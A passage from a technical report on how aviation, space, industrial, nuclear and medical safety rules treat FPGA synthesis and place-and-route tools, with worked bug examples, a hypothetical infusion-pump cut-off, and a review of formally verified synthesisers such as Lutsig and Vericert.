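Most simulators also measure code coverage, the share of the HDL that the tests have exercised. This function needs no assessment of its own if the team uses it only for that measurement. But if a program generates the tests and uses coverage to decide when the requirements have been fully verified, the agencies regard the coverage function as a verification tool, because an error in it could stop the testing too early.

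The FAA warns that most ready-made blocks from vendors were not developed to aviation standards. If the rudder limiter contained one, the applicant should find out whether the vendor discloses known errors. The verification plan should then cover the block itself, the block after synthesis and place and route, and its connections to the rest of the design.

### Does testing the finished chip count as checking synthesis?

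Testing the physical chip can reveal synthesiser errors, but only in behaviour that the tests cover. Neither agency names chip testing as an accepted or rejected way to assess a synthesiser. Both recommend testing the device in its intended environment and require enough coverage of the tool's output. EASA's SHARDELD study lists physical tests as a check on place and route but not on synthesis. There is no obvious technical reason for the difference, since a programmed chip contains whatever logic the synthesiser produced.

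The hard part is showing that test coverage is sufficient. Teams at DAL A often measure how much of the HDL their tests exercise, and the figure may be close to 100%. But the FAA notes that code coverage does not measure how completely the tests cover the requirements. Code coverage also provides even less information about the netlist.

In the Yosys shift bug, for example, the source was a single line with a three-bit input *w*, and the netlist was wrong only when *w* was 4. Running the line once, with any value of *w*, gives complete statement coverage. A stricter measure might require every bit of the input and output to take both values. Two tests, with *w* at 0 and at 7, meet that requirement, and the netlist is correct for both. The team could report full coverage by either measure and still load a faulty circuit into the chip.

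The same test results may have to support assessments of both the simulator and the synthesiser. Aldec's *Tool Assessment and Qualification Process* describes a product that replays the simulation tests on a physical FPGA, and presents this as an independent assessment of the simulator. A design team could use the same comparison to assess the synthesiser. Each assessment would then rely on the other tool, but if the chip and the simulation agree, a synthesis error that the tests triggered could have escaped detection only if the simulator made a matching error.

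The argument fails for tests that the team cannot run on the chip. The agencies accept that engineers may have to simulate the post-layout netlist to verify some requirements, such as those involving abnormal conditions or signals that do not reach a pin. The applicant should justify each exception. A second simulator would be most valuable in these cases, because the chip provides no check on the first.

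Testing a few chips also cannot establish that the design's timing will work across the permitted range of temperatures and supply voltages, on both slow and fast chips from the factory. The agencies mention static timing analysis, which adds up the worst-case delays along every path, as one method for checking this.

The SHARDELD contractor expects the chip vendor's timing analyser to be the most accurate, because it has detailed layout data. But the vendor usually supplies the place-and-route tool as well. If the delay figures for a chip are wrong, the place-and-route tool may choose a path that is too slow, and the timing analyser may approve it. Tests at extreme temperatures provide some protection, since they do not depend on the vendor's figures.

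For a complex DAL A device, chip tests alone are weak evidence that synthesis was correct. They are much stronger when combined with an equivalence proof, because the proof covers inputs nobody tested, and the tests cover place and route, the bitstream and the board. Certification reviewers have often accepted testing and review of the output without tool qualification. That practice is defensible only if the applicant can explain which errors the tests would have missed.

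### Does a good record carry over to a new release or chip?

Neither agency states how similar two releases must be for the record of one to support the other. The applicant has to identify the release and show that the record is relevant to the proposed use. If the record ends with the previous release, the applicant therefore has to make an argument about what has changed. Such an argument deserves careful scrutiny, because in tests of Vivado a newer release failed on designs that older ones had translated correctly.

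A credible history also takes more projects than most companies have. To be 95% confident that a tool gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 designs wrong, a company would need about 3,000 comparable designs without a tool error, each checked well enough to catch one. A company that completes 20 FPGA designs a year would take 150 years. A vendor's customers complete far more designs between them, but the vendor seldom knows how thoroughly each customer checked the result.

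When engineers move to another chip family, the synthesiser code that reads Verilog and works out the widths and signs of numbers may stay the same, so experience with it remains relevant. But the code that assigns logic to multipliers, memories and carry chains has to change with the chip. A long record on one family is therefore weak evidence that this code will work correctly on another, and even weaker evidence for place and route.

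The agencies address change more directly when a company reuses an approved device. A change to the design environment can invalidate the credit from the earlier approval, so the applicant has to assess its effects. Suppose the maker of the rudder limiter synthesises the unchanged RTL for a second aircraft with a new release of the synthesis tool. The new netlist may differ from the old one, and the checks done on the old netlist no longer apply. If the maker instead loads the original bitstream into the same type of chip, there is no tool change to assess.

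This gives companies a reason to keep old tools. Under DO-254, they should also be able to reproduce the hardware consistently, and EASA's SHARDELD study recommends tracking the chip libraries as well as the tool releases. A library update can change the result even when the tool's version number stays the same.

### What space agencies ask for

NASA's *Programmable Logic Devices (PLD) Handbook* (2013) gives guidance for FPGAs and similar chips. NASA reviewed it in June 2025 and made no technical changes. NASA does not class it as a mandatory standard, and it applies to contractors only to the extent their contracts require.

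The European documents are written as requirements. ECSS's *ASIC, FPGA and IP Core engineering* (2023), which covers the technical work, and its companion, *ASIC, FPGA and IP Core product assurance* (2023), together replaced a 2008 standard. The contract makes them binding on the supplier, and the customer and supplier may adapt them to the project.

| Stage | NASA handbook | ECSS engineering standard |
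|---|---|---|
| Tool release | Record the software versions used for the build | Confirm the planned release, its known bugs and its patches |
| After synthesis | Search the reports for unexpected elements, and check state machines and synchronisers | Verify the netlist, for example with a complete set of tests, timing analysis and formal verification |
| After layout | Analyse timing, and simulate with minimum, typical and maximum delays | Verify the new netlist, for example with timed simulation, timing analysis and formal methods |
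| Warnings | Understand and resolve all of them | Analyse and report major ones found during layout verification |
| Finished chip | Preferably test the final device with the final software | Test all requirements in a set-up that represents the intended system |

NASA's advice on warnings is stricter than the European rule, but it may be unrealistic for a team that faces more than 10,000 of them, as the designers of the helmet-mounted display did. The European rule is easier to follow, but someone has to decide which warnings are major.

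The NASA handbook describes specific problems to look for, including one in synchronisers. A synchroniser, usually two or three flip-flops in a row, gives a signal time to settle when it crosses from one clock to another. A synthesis tool may duplicate a flip-flop to drive more logic at high speed. If it duplicates the first one in a synchroniser, the two copies can settle on different values, and the circuit fails intermittently. An equivalence checker would treat the copies as identical, so NASA recommends constraints that prevent the duplication and a check that they worked.

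It also advises engineers to aim for a timing margin of at least 10% after the final layout. With a 50 MHz clock, which ticks every 20 nanoseconds, the slowest path should take no more than 18 nanoseconds. Engineers should also check the shortest delays against the fastest version of the chip, in case the vendor delivers a faster part than the one ordered.

The handbook is less careful about simulation. It states that passing a simulation of the final netlist with realistic delays "proves that the design is not altered" by synthesis and place and route. Simulating only selected inputs cannot prove this. The handbook also allows designers to rerun only some of their tests in this mode, since the full set can take too long. Its list of checks after place and route omits an equivalence check, which could prove that the logic is unchanged but would not cover the timing.

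NASA also allows a team to verify a prototype when the flight chip can be programmed only once and money or time is short. The prototype should closely resemble the flight chip, but if the two need separate runs of synthesis or place and route, a tool error could affect only the flight chip.

ECSS goes further than the aviation guidance in two respects. Suppliers must confirm known tool bugs and patches, however thoroughly they plan to check the tools' output. They must also verify the radiation protection in the RTL, in the netlist and again after layout. ECSS's suggested methods include inspecting the netlist and injecting faults in simulation, which could reveal merged TMR registers.

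The standard leaves more freedom in how to verify the netlist's ordinary functions. It mentions formal verification only as an example, so a customer could agree to simulation alone. The supplier must still identify each method's limits and explain how to counteract them. ECSS acknowledges that tests on the finished chip sometimes reveal design problems that earlier checks missed because of "tools or design kits limitations".

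FPGAs also do not have to undergo one important check. For ASICs, the supplier must have a way to verify that the layout matches the netlist, for example by extracting a netlist from the layout and comparing the two. For FPGAs, the standard calls for a test that the chip was programmed successfully, usually with tools from the FPGA's vendor. That test can catch a damaged or wrong file, but it would probably miss a bitstream that the vendor's software had encoded incorrectly, because the chip would still match the file.

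The ECSS requirements for a device depend on the consequences of a failure. ECSS assigns each device to a category from A, for consequences such as loss of life or of the whole system, to D, for minor effects on the mission. All requirements apply by default to categories A, B and C. Some do not apply to D, including formal control of the tools and input files, which would allow another engineer to reproduce the netlist.

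A chip that performs a function whose failure could be catastrophic belongs in category A, but it may move to B if a suitable backup exists. If the backup is also a chip, that chip belongs in category A. The category definitions do not mention tools, so both chips could come from the same synthesiser. A single bug in that synthesiser could then disable both the main function and the backup that justified the lower category.

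## What do the rules for industrial and medical equipment require?

IEC 61508, the general safety standard for industrial equipment, sets requirements for design tools and recommends measures for ASICs and FPGAs. Medical devices have no equivalent standard, so manufacturers have to work out how the rules on software, electrical equipment and quality management apply to a synthesis tool.

### Safety integrity levels

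The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998 and the second in 2010. The standard covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system acting when it has to. For example, a system may have to stop a motor before someone who has opened a guard can reach the moving parts. Committees have adapted the standard for process plants, machinery, motor drives and, as ISO 26262, for cars.

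A project assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how far the function has to reduce the risk. For functions that work continuously or often, each level sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, at most | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 thousand | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 110 years |
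| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 1,100 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 11,000 years |

The limit applies to the whole function, from sensor to actuator. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* (2018), a single chip in a SIL 3 function may therefore be allotted less than a tenth of the permitted rate. The article also expresses doubt that anyone could ever claim more than SIL 3 for one chip.

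These rates apply to parts that break at random. A heater cut-off with a wrongly widened limit fails at every reading from 192 to 959, so a failure rate per hour would be of little use. IEC 61508 classes this as a systematic fault and sets development measures intended to prevent such faults, with stricter measures at higher safety integrity levels.

A chip can therefore have two ratings. Analog Devices gives the example of a "SIL 2/3" chip, whose hardware is reliable enough for SIL 2 and whose development process met SIL 3. Two of these in parallel can perform a SIL 3 function, but two "SIL 2/2" chips cannot, because both may contain the same design fault.

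Testing alone can hardly make up for a weak process. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a presentation for the certification company UL Solutions, calculates how long software must run without failure to support a SIL 1 claim. If the average time to failure is *T*, the chance of surviving a test of length *t* is e^(−*t*/*T*), which falls to 5% when *t* is about 3*T*. If *T* is one million hours, the test takes about three million hours, or 340 years on a single unit. Each higher SIL multiplies the test time by ten.

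### How the standard classifies tools

Part 3 of IEC 61508 divides off-line tools, the programs that engineers use only during development, into three classes. Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Sense of Safety Standards* gives an EDA example of each:

| Class | What an error in the tool can do | Example | Other tools in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing that reaches the product directly or indirectly | Text editor | Configuration control tool |
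| T2 | Fail to reveal a defect, but not create one | Coverage measurement tool | Simulator, equivalence checker |
| T3 | Put an error into the product | Synthesis tool | Place-and-route tool |

For a T3 tool, the team needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. This evidence can come from validation, which involves testing the tool and recording the results, including any failures. If the evidence is unavailable, the team needs effective measures to control the failures that a tool fault could cause in the product. For example, the team could build two redundant channels with different synthesis tools.

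EL-Sayed notes that the team must also qualify each new version of a tool. The standard lets the team reuse evidence from the previous version if it can show that the new one is unlikely to contain significant new faults. That is hard to show for a synthesis tool whose source code is secret, and newer releases of Vivado have sometimes introduced bugs.

EL-Sayed's complaint that the 2010 edition's tool requirements do not become stricter as the SIL rises is fair. Much the same clause applies to a synthesiser for a SIL 1 conveyor as to one for a SIL 3 press. That clause requires the team to assess how much it relies on each T2 or T3 tool and how the tool could fail, but does not require this for T1 tools. EL-Sayed therefore goes too far in saying that the standard requires no analysis of the risks from tools.

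The classes are also broad. Equivalence checkers and coverage meters both belong to T2, although a false proof of equivalence can do more damage than a wrong coverage figure.

### Measures for ASICs and FPGAs

Part 3 deals with software, and engineers long disagreed about whether it applies to HDL. Corradi and Girardey (2013), in *Developing FPGA applications for Edition 2 of the IEC 61508 Safety Standard*, complained that the industry had no consensus on whether to certify FPGAs as hardware or software. Analog Devices says that a team that follows Annex F of Part 2, which covers digital chips, and the rest of the standard will do all the necessary work whether the design is classed as hardware or software.

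Annex F has one table of measures for ASICs and another for FPGAs and similar chips. It marks each measure as recommended or highly recommended, depending on the SIL, and sometimes offers alternatives. Stiemke (2012), in *Safety Integrity Level Compliant Programmable System Design*, goes through the measures for FPGAs:

| Step | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| Design | Coding guidelines, proven simulators, validated ready-made blocks |
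| Synthesis | Internal consistency checks, the chip vendor's requirements, proven synthesis tools and libraries |
| Place and route | Timing analysis, evidence for the blocks built into the chip |
| Manufacturing | Quality management, a proven process and a proven series of chips |

For synthesis, the annex also lists netlist simulation and formal equivalence checking. Only these two measures could directly expose an error that the synthesis tool introduced into the project's own design.

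One of the hardest measures for ASICs is the factory test, which for SIL 3 must detect 99% of stuck-at faults (signals permanently stuck at 0 or 1). It does little to catch tool bugs because it compares each chip with its netlist, so a chip made faithfully from a wrong netlist would pass.

By Stiemke's count, about a quarter of the measures require something to be "proven in use". For tools, the annex suggests that 18 months of use on projects of similar complexity is reasonable. Analog Devices takes this to mean that the full tool requirements of Part 3 no longer apply to a tool with that much use.

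Eighteen months is a short track record for a synthesis tool. A company might finish only a handful of designs in that time, and even 30 designs without a detected error would be statistically consistent with an error rate of up to 10%. AMD also releases two main versions of Vivado a year. If the 18 months must all be with one release, the team will be using an old version, and if they can span several, the record will combine results from tools with different bugs.

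Even a small change to the HDL can undo earlier validation. Stiemke shows a chip in which changing one block of logic makes the tool move three others that nobody has edited. The timing of those three blocks may now be different, so the team often has to start validation again.

An article published by Design & Reuse recommends more than the standard does. It advises teams to synthesise SIL 3 designs with two different tools and to check that neither synthesis nor place and route has removed wanted logic. This check could catch merged TMR registers.

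### The third edition

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still current in early December 2026. Voting on Parts 2 and 3 of the third edition closed on 13 November, but IEC (2026) still lists Part 3 as in development. The certification company exida says publication is planned for late 2026 or early 2027.

The new edition covers chips in much more detail. The second edition has about 27 pages on semiconductors, most of them in Parts 2 and 7. According to exida, a new Part 2-1 has more than 100 pages on them. IEC has moved Annex F from Part 2 to this new part. The new part is normative, so anyone who claims compliance must follow it, whereas Stiemke described Annex F as informative.

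Part 3 gets a new Annex H on confidence in tools. It was already normative in the voting draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). EL-Sayed described an earlier draft of the scheme, in which the evidence a tool needs depends on what it does, on the SIL and on how well the team can detect its errors. The result is a confidence level from 1 to 4. For tools that can introduce errors, such as synthesisers, the minimum levels were:

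| SIL | Errors detectable in the tool's direct output | Errors detectable only in data derived from it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If the heater cut-off has to meet SIL 3, the level the synthesiser needs depends on how the team checks its output. If the team proves the netlist equivalent to the RTL, the proof detects errors in the synthesiser's direct output, and the tool needs only level 1. For that level, the draft highly recommended little more than the tool's user documentation and a plan for using the tool. If the team instead relies on tests of the programmed chip, it checks the netlist only indirectly, after place and route, and the tool needs level 2. Without either check, the tool needs level 3, for which the draft highly recommended evidence that vendors rarely release, showing how they specified and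 verified the tool.

The scheme would address EL-Sayed's complaint that tool requirements do not depend on the SIL. Much like DO-254, it also gives credit for independent checks, but at the higher levels these checks do not end the assessment. The published text may differ from the 2024 draft.

### Nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has its own standard for chips designed in HDL. IEC 62566, published in 2012, covers devices that perform category A functions, the ones most important to a plant's safety, and a second part from 2020 covers categories B and C. The standard treats "HDL-programmed devices" as a separate type, which avoids the argument over whether they are hardware or software. It covers development from requirements to production, with separate clauses on ready-made blocks, design tools and faults that could disable several channels at once.

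In the United States, the NRC bases its reviews mainly on standards from the engineering association IEEE. One of them, IEEE 7-4.3.2, originally dealt with computers, but the 2016 edition applies to "programmable digital devices", which include FPGAs. The NRC endorsed that edition in 2023. The 2003 edition already let teams justify a tool either by validating the features they needed or by using it so that later verification would catch the defects it missed.

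In March 2009, the NRC approved an FPGA-based safety system for the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. The system controls the valves that isolate the main steam and feedwater lines. CS Innovations built it on a platform called the Advanced Logic System, which the NRC approved in 2013 for use at other plants, subject to conditions for each plant.

As one of the platform's defences, the designers synthesise the same HDL twice with different settings and put both versions on the chip, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. This could catch a bug in an optimisation that only one version uses. It would not catch an error the tool makes before optimisation, such as widening a number incorrectly, because both versions would contain it. The platform can also use two separately written HDL designs, which protects better unless both use the construct that triggers the bug.

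The approval shows that a regulator can accept FPGAs in a reactor's safety systems. It is weak evidence about the tools, because the NRC approved a system with several layers of checks around them.

### What a tool certificate covers

Makers of industrial equipment can buy FPGA tools that come with a safety certificate. Tool vendors get the certificate from private assessment companies they hire, such as TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland. Government regulators are normally not involved.

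Microchip's *Libero® SoC Design Suite 2023.2 SP1 Receives TÜV® Rhineland Functional Safety Certification* shows how specific a certificate can be:

| Question | Answer for Libero |
|---|---|
| Who issued it? | TÜV Rheinland |
| Which version? | 2023.2 SP1 |
| Which chips? | The SmartFusion 2 and IGLOO 2 families |
| Which standards? | IEC 61508 up to SIL 3, and ISO 26262 up to ASIL D, the highest automotive level |
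| Which steps? | The "full toolchain", which the announcement does not break down |
| What does it cost? | $10,000, with a licence for 20 years of archival use |

Buyers should check the certificate's report to see which steps it covers, because Libero includes a synthesis program from another company, Synopsys, which the certificate may or may not cover. The long archival licence suits industrial equipment, whose makers may need to rebuild a bitstream decades later with the original tool.

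The conditions on the user can be substantial. The previously certified version, 11.8 SP4, had known problems, and Microchip required users to apply manual workarounds from a published list of errata. An engineer who had not read the list could still have produced a faulty chip with the certified tool. So a tool with known bugs can be certified, as long as the vendor documents them and explains how to avoid them.

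The terms of many certificates come from ISO 26262, which rates tools by tool confidence level (TCL). The rating depends on whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error or miss one, and on how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or detect it:

- If the tool cannot affect safety, or later steps would very probably catch its errors, it gets TCL1 and needs no qualification.
- If later steps would catch its errors with medium confidence, it gets TCL2.
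- In all other cases it gets TCL3.

EL-Sayed lists four ways to qualify a tool at the upper two levels: experience from use, validation, an evaluation of how the vendor developed it, and development to a safety standard. The same synthesiser can be TCL1 in a project with a full equivalence check and TCL3 in one without. A vendor does not know its customers' projects, so it has to base its certification on an assumed workflow. Siemens' *Leveraging ISO 26262 tool certification in IEC 61508* explains how teams can reuse such a certification in industrial projects. Teams that do so have to follow the assumed workflow or justify the differences.

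Xilinx (2013) announced a design method and tools certified by TÜV SÜD, and advertised them for factories and medical equipment. Xilinx (2014) also offered the package for DO-254 projects in a product brief, although a TÜV certificate does not replace the tool assessment that each aviation project needs. Xilinx later reported that TÜV SÜD had certified Vivado under IEC 61508, and Cosgrove and colleagues write that the tool conforms to both that standard and ISO 26262.

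Confirmed bugs have nevertheless been found in later releases, including mis-syntheses that VERMEI exposed in version 2023.2 and a place-and-route error that FUZNET exposed in 2024.2. A certificate therefore doesn't prove that a tool translates every design correctly, and it would be a mistake to stop checking netlists because of one. Cosgrove and colleagues call certification "neither necessary nor sufficient" for ruling out all bugs.

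The assessors could have done their work well and still missed the bug, because an assessor mostly examines how a vendor develops, tests and corrects a tool, which can reduce the number of bugs without eliminating them. Cosgrove and colleagues also do not say whether the certificate covered version 2024.2, or the conversion of elements from other chip families, where the confirmed bug occurred. If the certified workflow includes a check after place and route, a team that followed the workflow might have caught the error.

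The bugs also don't show whether certified tools are better than uncertified ones, because nobody seems to have run the same fuzzer on certified and uncertified releases of comparable tools. But certified tools usually come with a safety manual and a list of known problems.

That list needs regular attention. In its *Design Advisory for UltraScale+ and Zynq UltraScale+* (2023), AMD told customers with projects under IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 that it had corrected its safety analysis and software for those chips. A team that stopped checking for updates after filing the certificate would have kept using the old figures.

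### Does FPGA logic count as medical software?

Vendors sell safety-certified tools to medical companies too. Microchip's *Functional Safety* lists IEC 61508 for industrial and medical products. MathWorks' *ASIC and FPGA Workflow for ISO 26262 and IEC 61508* describes a TÜV SÜD certificate for HDL Coder, which generates HDL from diagrams. The certificate also names IEC 62304, the main standard for medical device software, but it is doubtful that this standard applies to ordinary FPGA logic.

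A 2015 amendment describes the standard's processes as intended for software that runs on a processor, either directly or through another program such as an interpreter. A comparison built from lookup tables doesn't run on a processor in either way. If engineers configure part of an FPGA as a processor, the program that runs on it is clearly software, but the processor's own logic is not.

There is a reasonable case for treating the logic as software anyway, because it shares the features that make software prone to design errors. Engineers write it as text, a tool translates it, and they can replace the resulting file in a finished product. Cybersecurity guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, mentions programmable logic alongside software. This suggests the agency sees similar risks in both, but the guidance does not change the scope of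 IEC 62304.

IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, has a clause on programmable systems. The standard defines a programmable subsystem as one based on one or more central processing units, including their software, so an FPGA with no processor doesn't fit the definition.

However, most medical devices with an FPGA also contain a processor, and the clause then covers the whole device if the programmable part matters for safety. The manufacturer must choose "suitably validated tools" to implement each measure that controls a risk. If the FPGA is there to stop the device when its software goes wrong, the synthesiser that produces the FPGA's netlist is arguably one of those tools. The clause does not specify how to validate it.

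Read literally, IEC 62304 does not cover FPGA logic, and IEC 60601-1 covers it only as part of a larger system. IEC 62304 assigns software to class A, B or C, where C means that a failure could lead to death or serious injury. Since 2015, manufacturers may take external safeguards, including hardware, into account when choosing the class. An FPGA cut-off can therefore justify a lower class and less documentation for the software, even though IEC 62304 sets no requirements for the cut-off itself. If the synthesis tool implements the cut-off incorrectly, the lower class is no longer justified, without anyone noticing.

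A manufacturer can choose to apply IEC 62304 to its HDL, but the standard has few requirements for tools. For classes B and C, the manufacturer must control the tools and settings that could affect the software and record how it built the released version. For class C, the development plan must also name the tools. The standard does not require anyone to show that a compiler, or by analogy a synthesiser, works correctly.

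No widely used medical standard covers chip design the way DO-254 does in aviation. Verification Academy's *Functional Safety*, which lists safety standards by industry, gives DO-254 for airborne hardware but only IEC 62304 and ISO 14971, a standard on risk management, for medical devices.

### What the quality rules demand of design tools

The clearest medical requirement for tools comes from ISO 13485, the quality management standard for device manufacturers. The 2016 edition requires manufacturers to validate software used in their quality management system before first use and, where appropriate, after changes. The effort must be proportionate to the risk. Design is part of the quality system, and a 2017 companion guide, ISO/TR 80002-2, explicitly includes software used in device design. The requirement therefore appears to cover synthesisers, although neither document mentions them specifically.

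Validation here means showing that the tool is suitable for its intended use, which is much less than proving it correct for every design. ISO 13485 separately requires design verification, in which the manufacturer confirms that the results of the design work, including the netlist and the bitstream, meet the original requirements. A thorough check of a synthesiser's output could reasonably support both tool validation and design verification.

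ISO 13485 has been part of US federal law since 2 February 2026, when the FDA's Quality Management System Regulation came into force and adopted it by reference. The previous rule already required manufacturers to validate software used in production or the quality system.

The FDA's guidance on computer software assurance, completed in September 2025, explains its approach to such software. The manufacturer identifies what it uses the software for, judges whether a failure could foreseeably compromise safety, chooses tests to match the risk and keeps a record. It may also consider evidence from the vendor and whether later steps would catch an error. The guidance focuses on production and quality records. It gives no example of an EDA tool and does not cover the verification of software inside a device.

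Even so, the guidance's method suits a synthesiser well. Failure of a tool that builds a life-saving cut-off would be high-risk, so the guidance would favour planned, documented tests over informal ones. An equivalence check of each released netlist would count as a later step that catches errors.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires devices with programmable electronic systems to work repeatably and reliably, manufacturers to limit the consequences of a single fault, and software to be developed according to the state of the art. It does not mention design tools, but manufacturers commonly follow the European version of ISO 13485 to meet its quality-system requirements, so the practical demands on tools are close to those in the United States.

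### An infusion pump with an FPGA cut-off

In a hypothetical pump that delivers a strong painkiller, a processor controls the motor, and a sensor sends one pulse for every 0.01 millilitres delivered. The highest permitted rate is 12 millilitres an hour, or 20 pulses a minute. A separate FPGA counts the pulses and stops the motor if it counts more than 25 in a minute.

The limit of 25 is 11001 in binary. If the synthesiser fills it up to eight bits with 1s instead of 0s, the limit becomes 11111001, or 249. If a software fault then drove the motor at 100 millilitres an hour, over eight times the permitted maximum, the FPGA would count about 167 pulses a minute. Because that is below 249, it would take no action, and a 50-millilitre syringe would be empty in half an hour.

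The table lists what each rule would require about the synthesiser:

| Rule | Does it apply to the synthesiser? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Only if the manufacturer or a customer chooses to use it | Conformance evidence for a T3 tool, or a proven record under Annex F, plus a check of the netlist |
| IEC 62304 | Probably not, for logic without a processor | If applied voluntarily: tool version, settings and build procedure |
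| IEC 60601-1 | Arguably, because the cut-off controls a risk | A "suitably validated" tool, with no method specified |
| ISO 14971 | Silent on tools | An analysis of what happens if the cut-off fails, whatever the cause |
| ISO 13485 | Very probably | Validation for the intended use, records, and verification of the design |
| FDA quality regulation | As ISO 13485 | As ISO 13485 |
| FDA software assurance guidance | Silent on EDA tools | By analogy: intended use, risk, test results and conclusion |
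| EU Medical Device Regulation | Silent on tools | Reliable operation and protection against single faults |

None of the medical rules requires an equivalence check, a second synthesiser, a simulation of the netlist or a certified tool. A tool's certificate could contribute to the validation under ISO 13485, but it would not show that this pump's netlist is correct.

The manufacturer could produce much better evidence with little effort. The cut-off is small enough for an equivalence checker to prove in seconds, and a tester could feed the finished FPGA 25, 26 and 167 pulses a minute and see when the motor stops. The test at 26 would expose the wrong limit. The record should identify the synthesiser's version and settings.

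A regulator may not ask to see this evidence. The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps recommends that manufacturers submit a safety assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the pump is safe. A reviewer who read that the FPGA prevents overdoses could ask how the manufacturer knows that the chip matches its design. But the guidance doesn't mention synthesis, and a manufacturer that had never considered it could assume in its case that the tool introduced no errors.

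## Can a synthesis tool be proved correct?

The maker of the infusion pump could reasonably assume that synthesis added no errors if someone had proved the synthesiser correct. Researchers have proved a few experimental tools correct. The best documented are Lutsig, for logic synthesis, and Vericert, for high-level synthesis (HLS). Each accepts only part of its source language, and its output still has to go through place-and-route software that nobody has proved correct.

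### Proving the tool or checking its output

A proof about a tool covers every design the tool accepts. The rule for widening numbers shows how such a proof can expose a bug. Putting zeros in front of an unsigned *k*-bit number to make it *n* bits long leaves its value unchanged, but putting 1s in front adds

2ⁿ − 2ᵏ.

For the heater's limit, 2ⁿ − 2ᵏ is 1,024 − 256 = 768, and adding that to 191 gives the wrong limit of 959. To prove that padding with 1s preserves the value, a programmer would have to show that this difference is zero. It isn't zero whenever *n* is larger than *k*, so the proof would fail no matter which constants anyone had tested.

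Synthesis tools contain too many rules for people to check proofs of their correctness reliably by hand. Researchers therefore write these proofs in a proof assistant, such as HOL4, Coq (now Rocq) or Lean, which checks every step.

The alternative is translation validation, which leaves the tool unproved and checks each output against its input. Equivalence checking of netlists is the usual example in hardware. The tool can then use any optimisation, and a new release needs no new proof. But the check has to run for every design, it may fail to prove a correct translation, and the validator may itself have bugs. In *Formal Verification of High-Level Synthesis*, Herklotz, Pollard and colleagues (2021) write that with Catapult C, a commercial HLS tool, experts may have to adjust the C program several times before validation succeeds. They think validation gives a full guarantee only if the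 validator has also been proved correct.

### Lutsig: from Verilog to a netlist

*Lutsig* (Lööw, 2021) describes a synthesis tool for a family of Xilinx FPGAs. Most of the tool has been proved correct in HOL4. *Formal Verification of Hardware Synthesis* (2013) describes an earlier compiler that was proved correct, but it started from a higher-level language than Verilog and did not map the circuit onto a particular chip's elements.

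Lutsig's main theorem concerns designs that it translates without reporting an error. For any inputs and any number of clock ticks, the netlist's registers hold values that the Verilog source allows. There are three conditions:

- The source must not mix Verilog's immediate and delayed assignments to the same variable.
- The source must not run into an error, such as reading bit 12 of a ten-bit signal. The engineer has to prove this separately.
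- The guarantee covers only registers that the engineer has told Lutsig to keep, because it may remove others.

Like an equivalence check, the theorem does not guarantee that synthesis preserves redundancy. An engineer could tell Lutsig to keep all three copies of a register, but a future optimisation could still simplify the voter without violating the theorem.

The 2021 version accepts a small subset of Verilog. A design can have only one module, and the operators include AND, OR, NOT, equality and addition but not "greater than". An engineer would have to rewrite the heater's comparison with 191 as a test of the top four bits. The engineer would then be doing an optimisation that the tool would otherwise do, and could get it wrong, but can prove the new formula in HOL4.

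Lutsig also leaves out Verilog's automatic widening of numbers, which Lööw calls "simple but uninteresting to support". Widths have caused many of the bugs in ordinary synthesis tools, even if they would be simple and uninteresting to handle in the proof.

Lutsig uses translation validation for the last step, which groups gates into lookup tables. An unproved program chooses the groups, and a SAT solver checks that each table matches the gates it replaces. HOL4 then reconstructs a proof from the solver's answer, so a faulty solver cannot cause a wrong table to be accepted.

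The user still has to trust HOL4, the formal description of the chip's elements, and an unverified program that writes the netlist to a file. Anyone who starts from ordinary Verilog text also relies on a parser, and the one in Lutsig's public repository, *Verilog development and verification project for HOL4*, is unverified. Lööw's method avoids the parser by starting with a circuit written in HOL4 and deriving the Verilog from it with a proof. The final theorem then relates the netlist directly to the specification, so it holds even if someone has misunderstood Verilog.

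The specification can still be wrong for the intended use. Lööw's example is a filter that averages the last four readings. Both its specification and its circuit add the readings in eight bits, so the sum wraps around at 256. Four readings of 100 add up to 400, which becomes 144, and the filter outputs 36. This hardly matters in a demonstration, but a heater cut-off with the same filter could miss a dangerous temperature even if the circuit had been proved to match its specification.

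### Vericert: from C to Verilog

Vericert extends CompCert, a C compiler proved correct in Coq, with steps that produce Verilog. Its correctness theorem guarantees that if Vericert successfully translates a C program that has no undefined behavior, the resulting Verilog, when simulated, behaves as the C program does. The theorem does not guarantee that Vericert can translate every valid program.

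Vericert supports 32-bit integer arithmetic, local arrays, loops and function calls, but not fractions, global variables or recursion. Its correctness theorem covers only programs without inputs, which is a more serious restriction for safety functions. Vericert can translate a program whose main function takes arguments, but the proof does not cover the result.

Herklotz and colleagues write that users need to trust only the formal descriptions of C and Verilog, and that the Verilog description is just 431 lines long. Their own tests showed that users have to trust more than these descriptions. They gave Vericert 155,267 random C programs, and it rejected 74% of them, mostly because they used unsupported operations. Of the roughly 40,400 programs it translated, 39 gave wrong results.

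All 39 failures came from the unproved code that writes out the finished Verilog. It printed the symbol `!` where the circuit needed `~`. For the four-bit number 0101, `~` flips every bit and gives 1010, while `!` gives 0 because it returns 1 only when the number is zero. After the researchers corrected the symbol, every translated program passed. Fuzzing is therefore worthwhile even for a proved tool, because it also tests the parts outside the proof.

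### An unproved scheduler with a proved checker

Circuits produced by the first version of Vericert performed only one operation per clock tick. Faster circuits need a scheduler, which decides which operations can share a tick. Herklotz and Wickerson (2024) added one in *Hyperblock Scheduling for Verified High-Level Synthesis*, and proved that a checker for its output is correct, rather than proving the scheduler itself correct.

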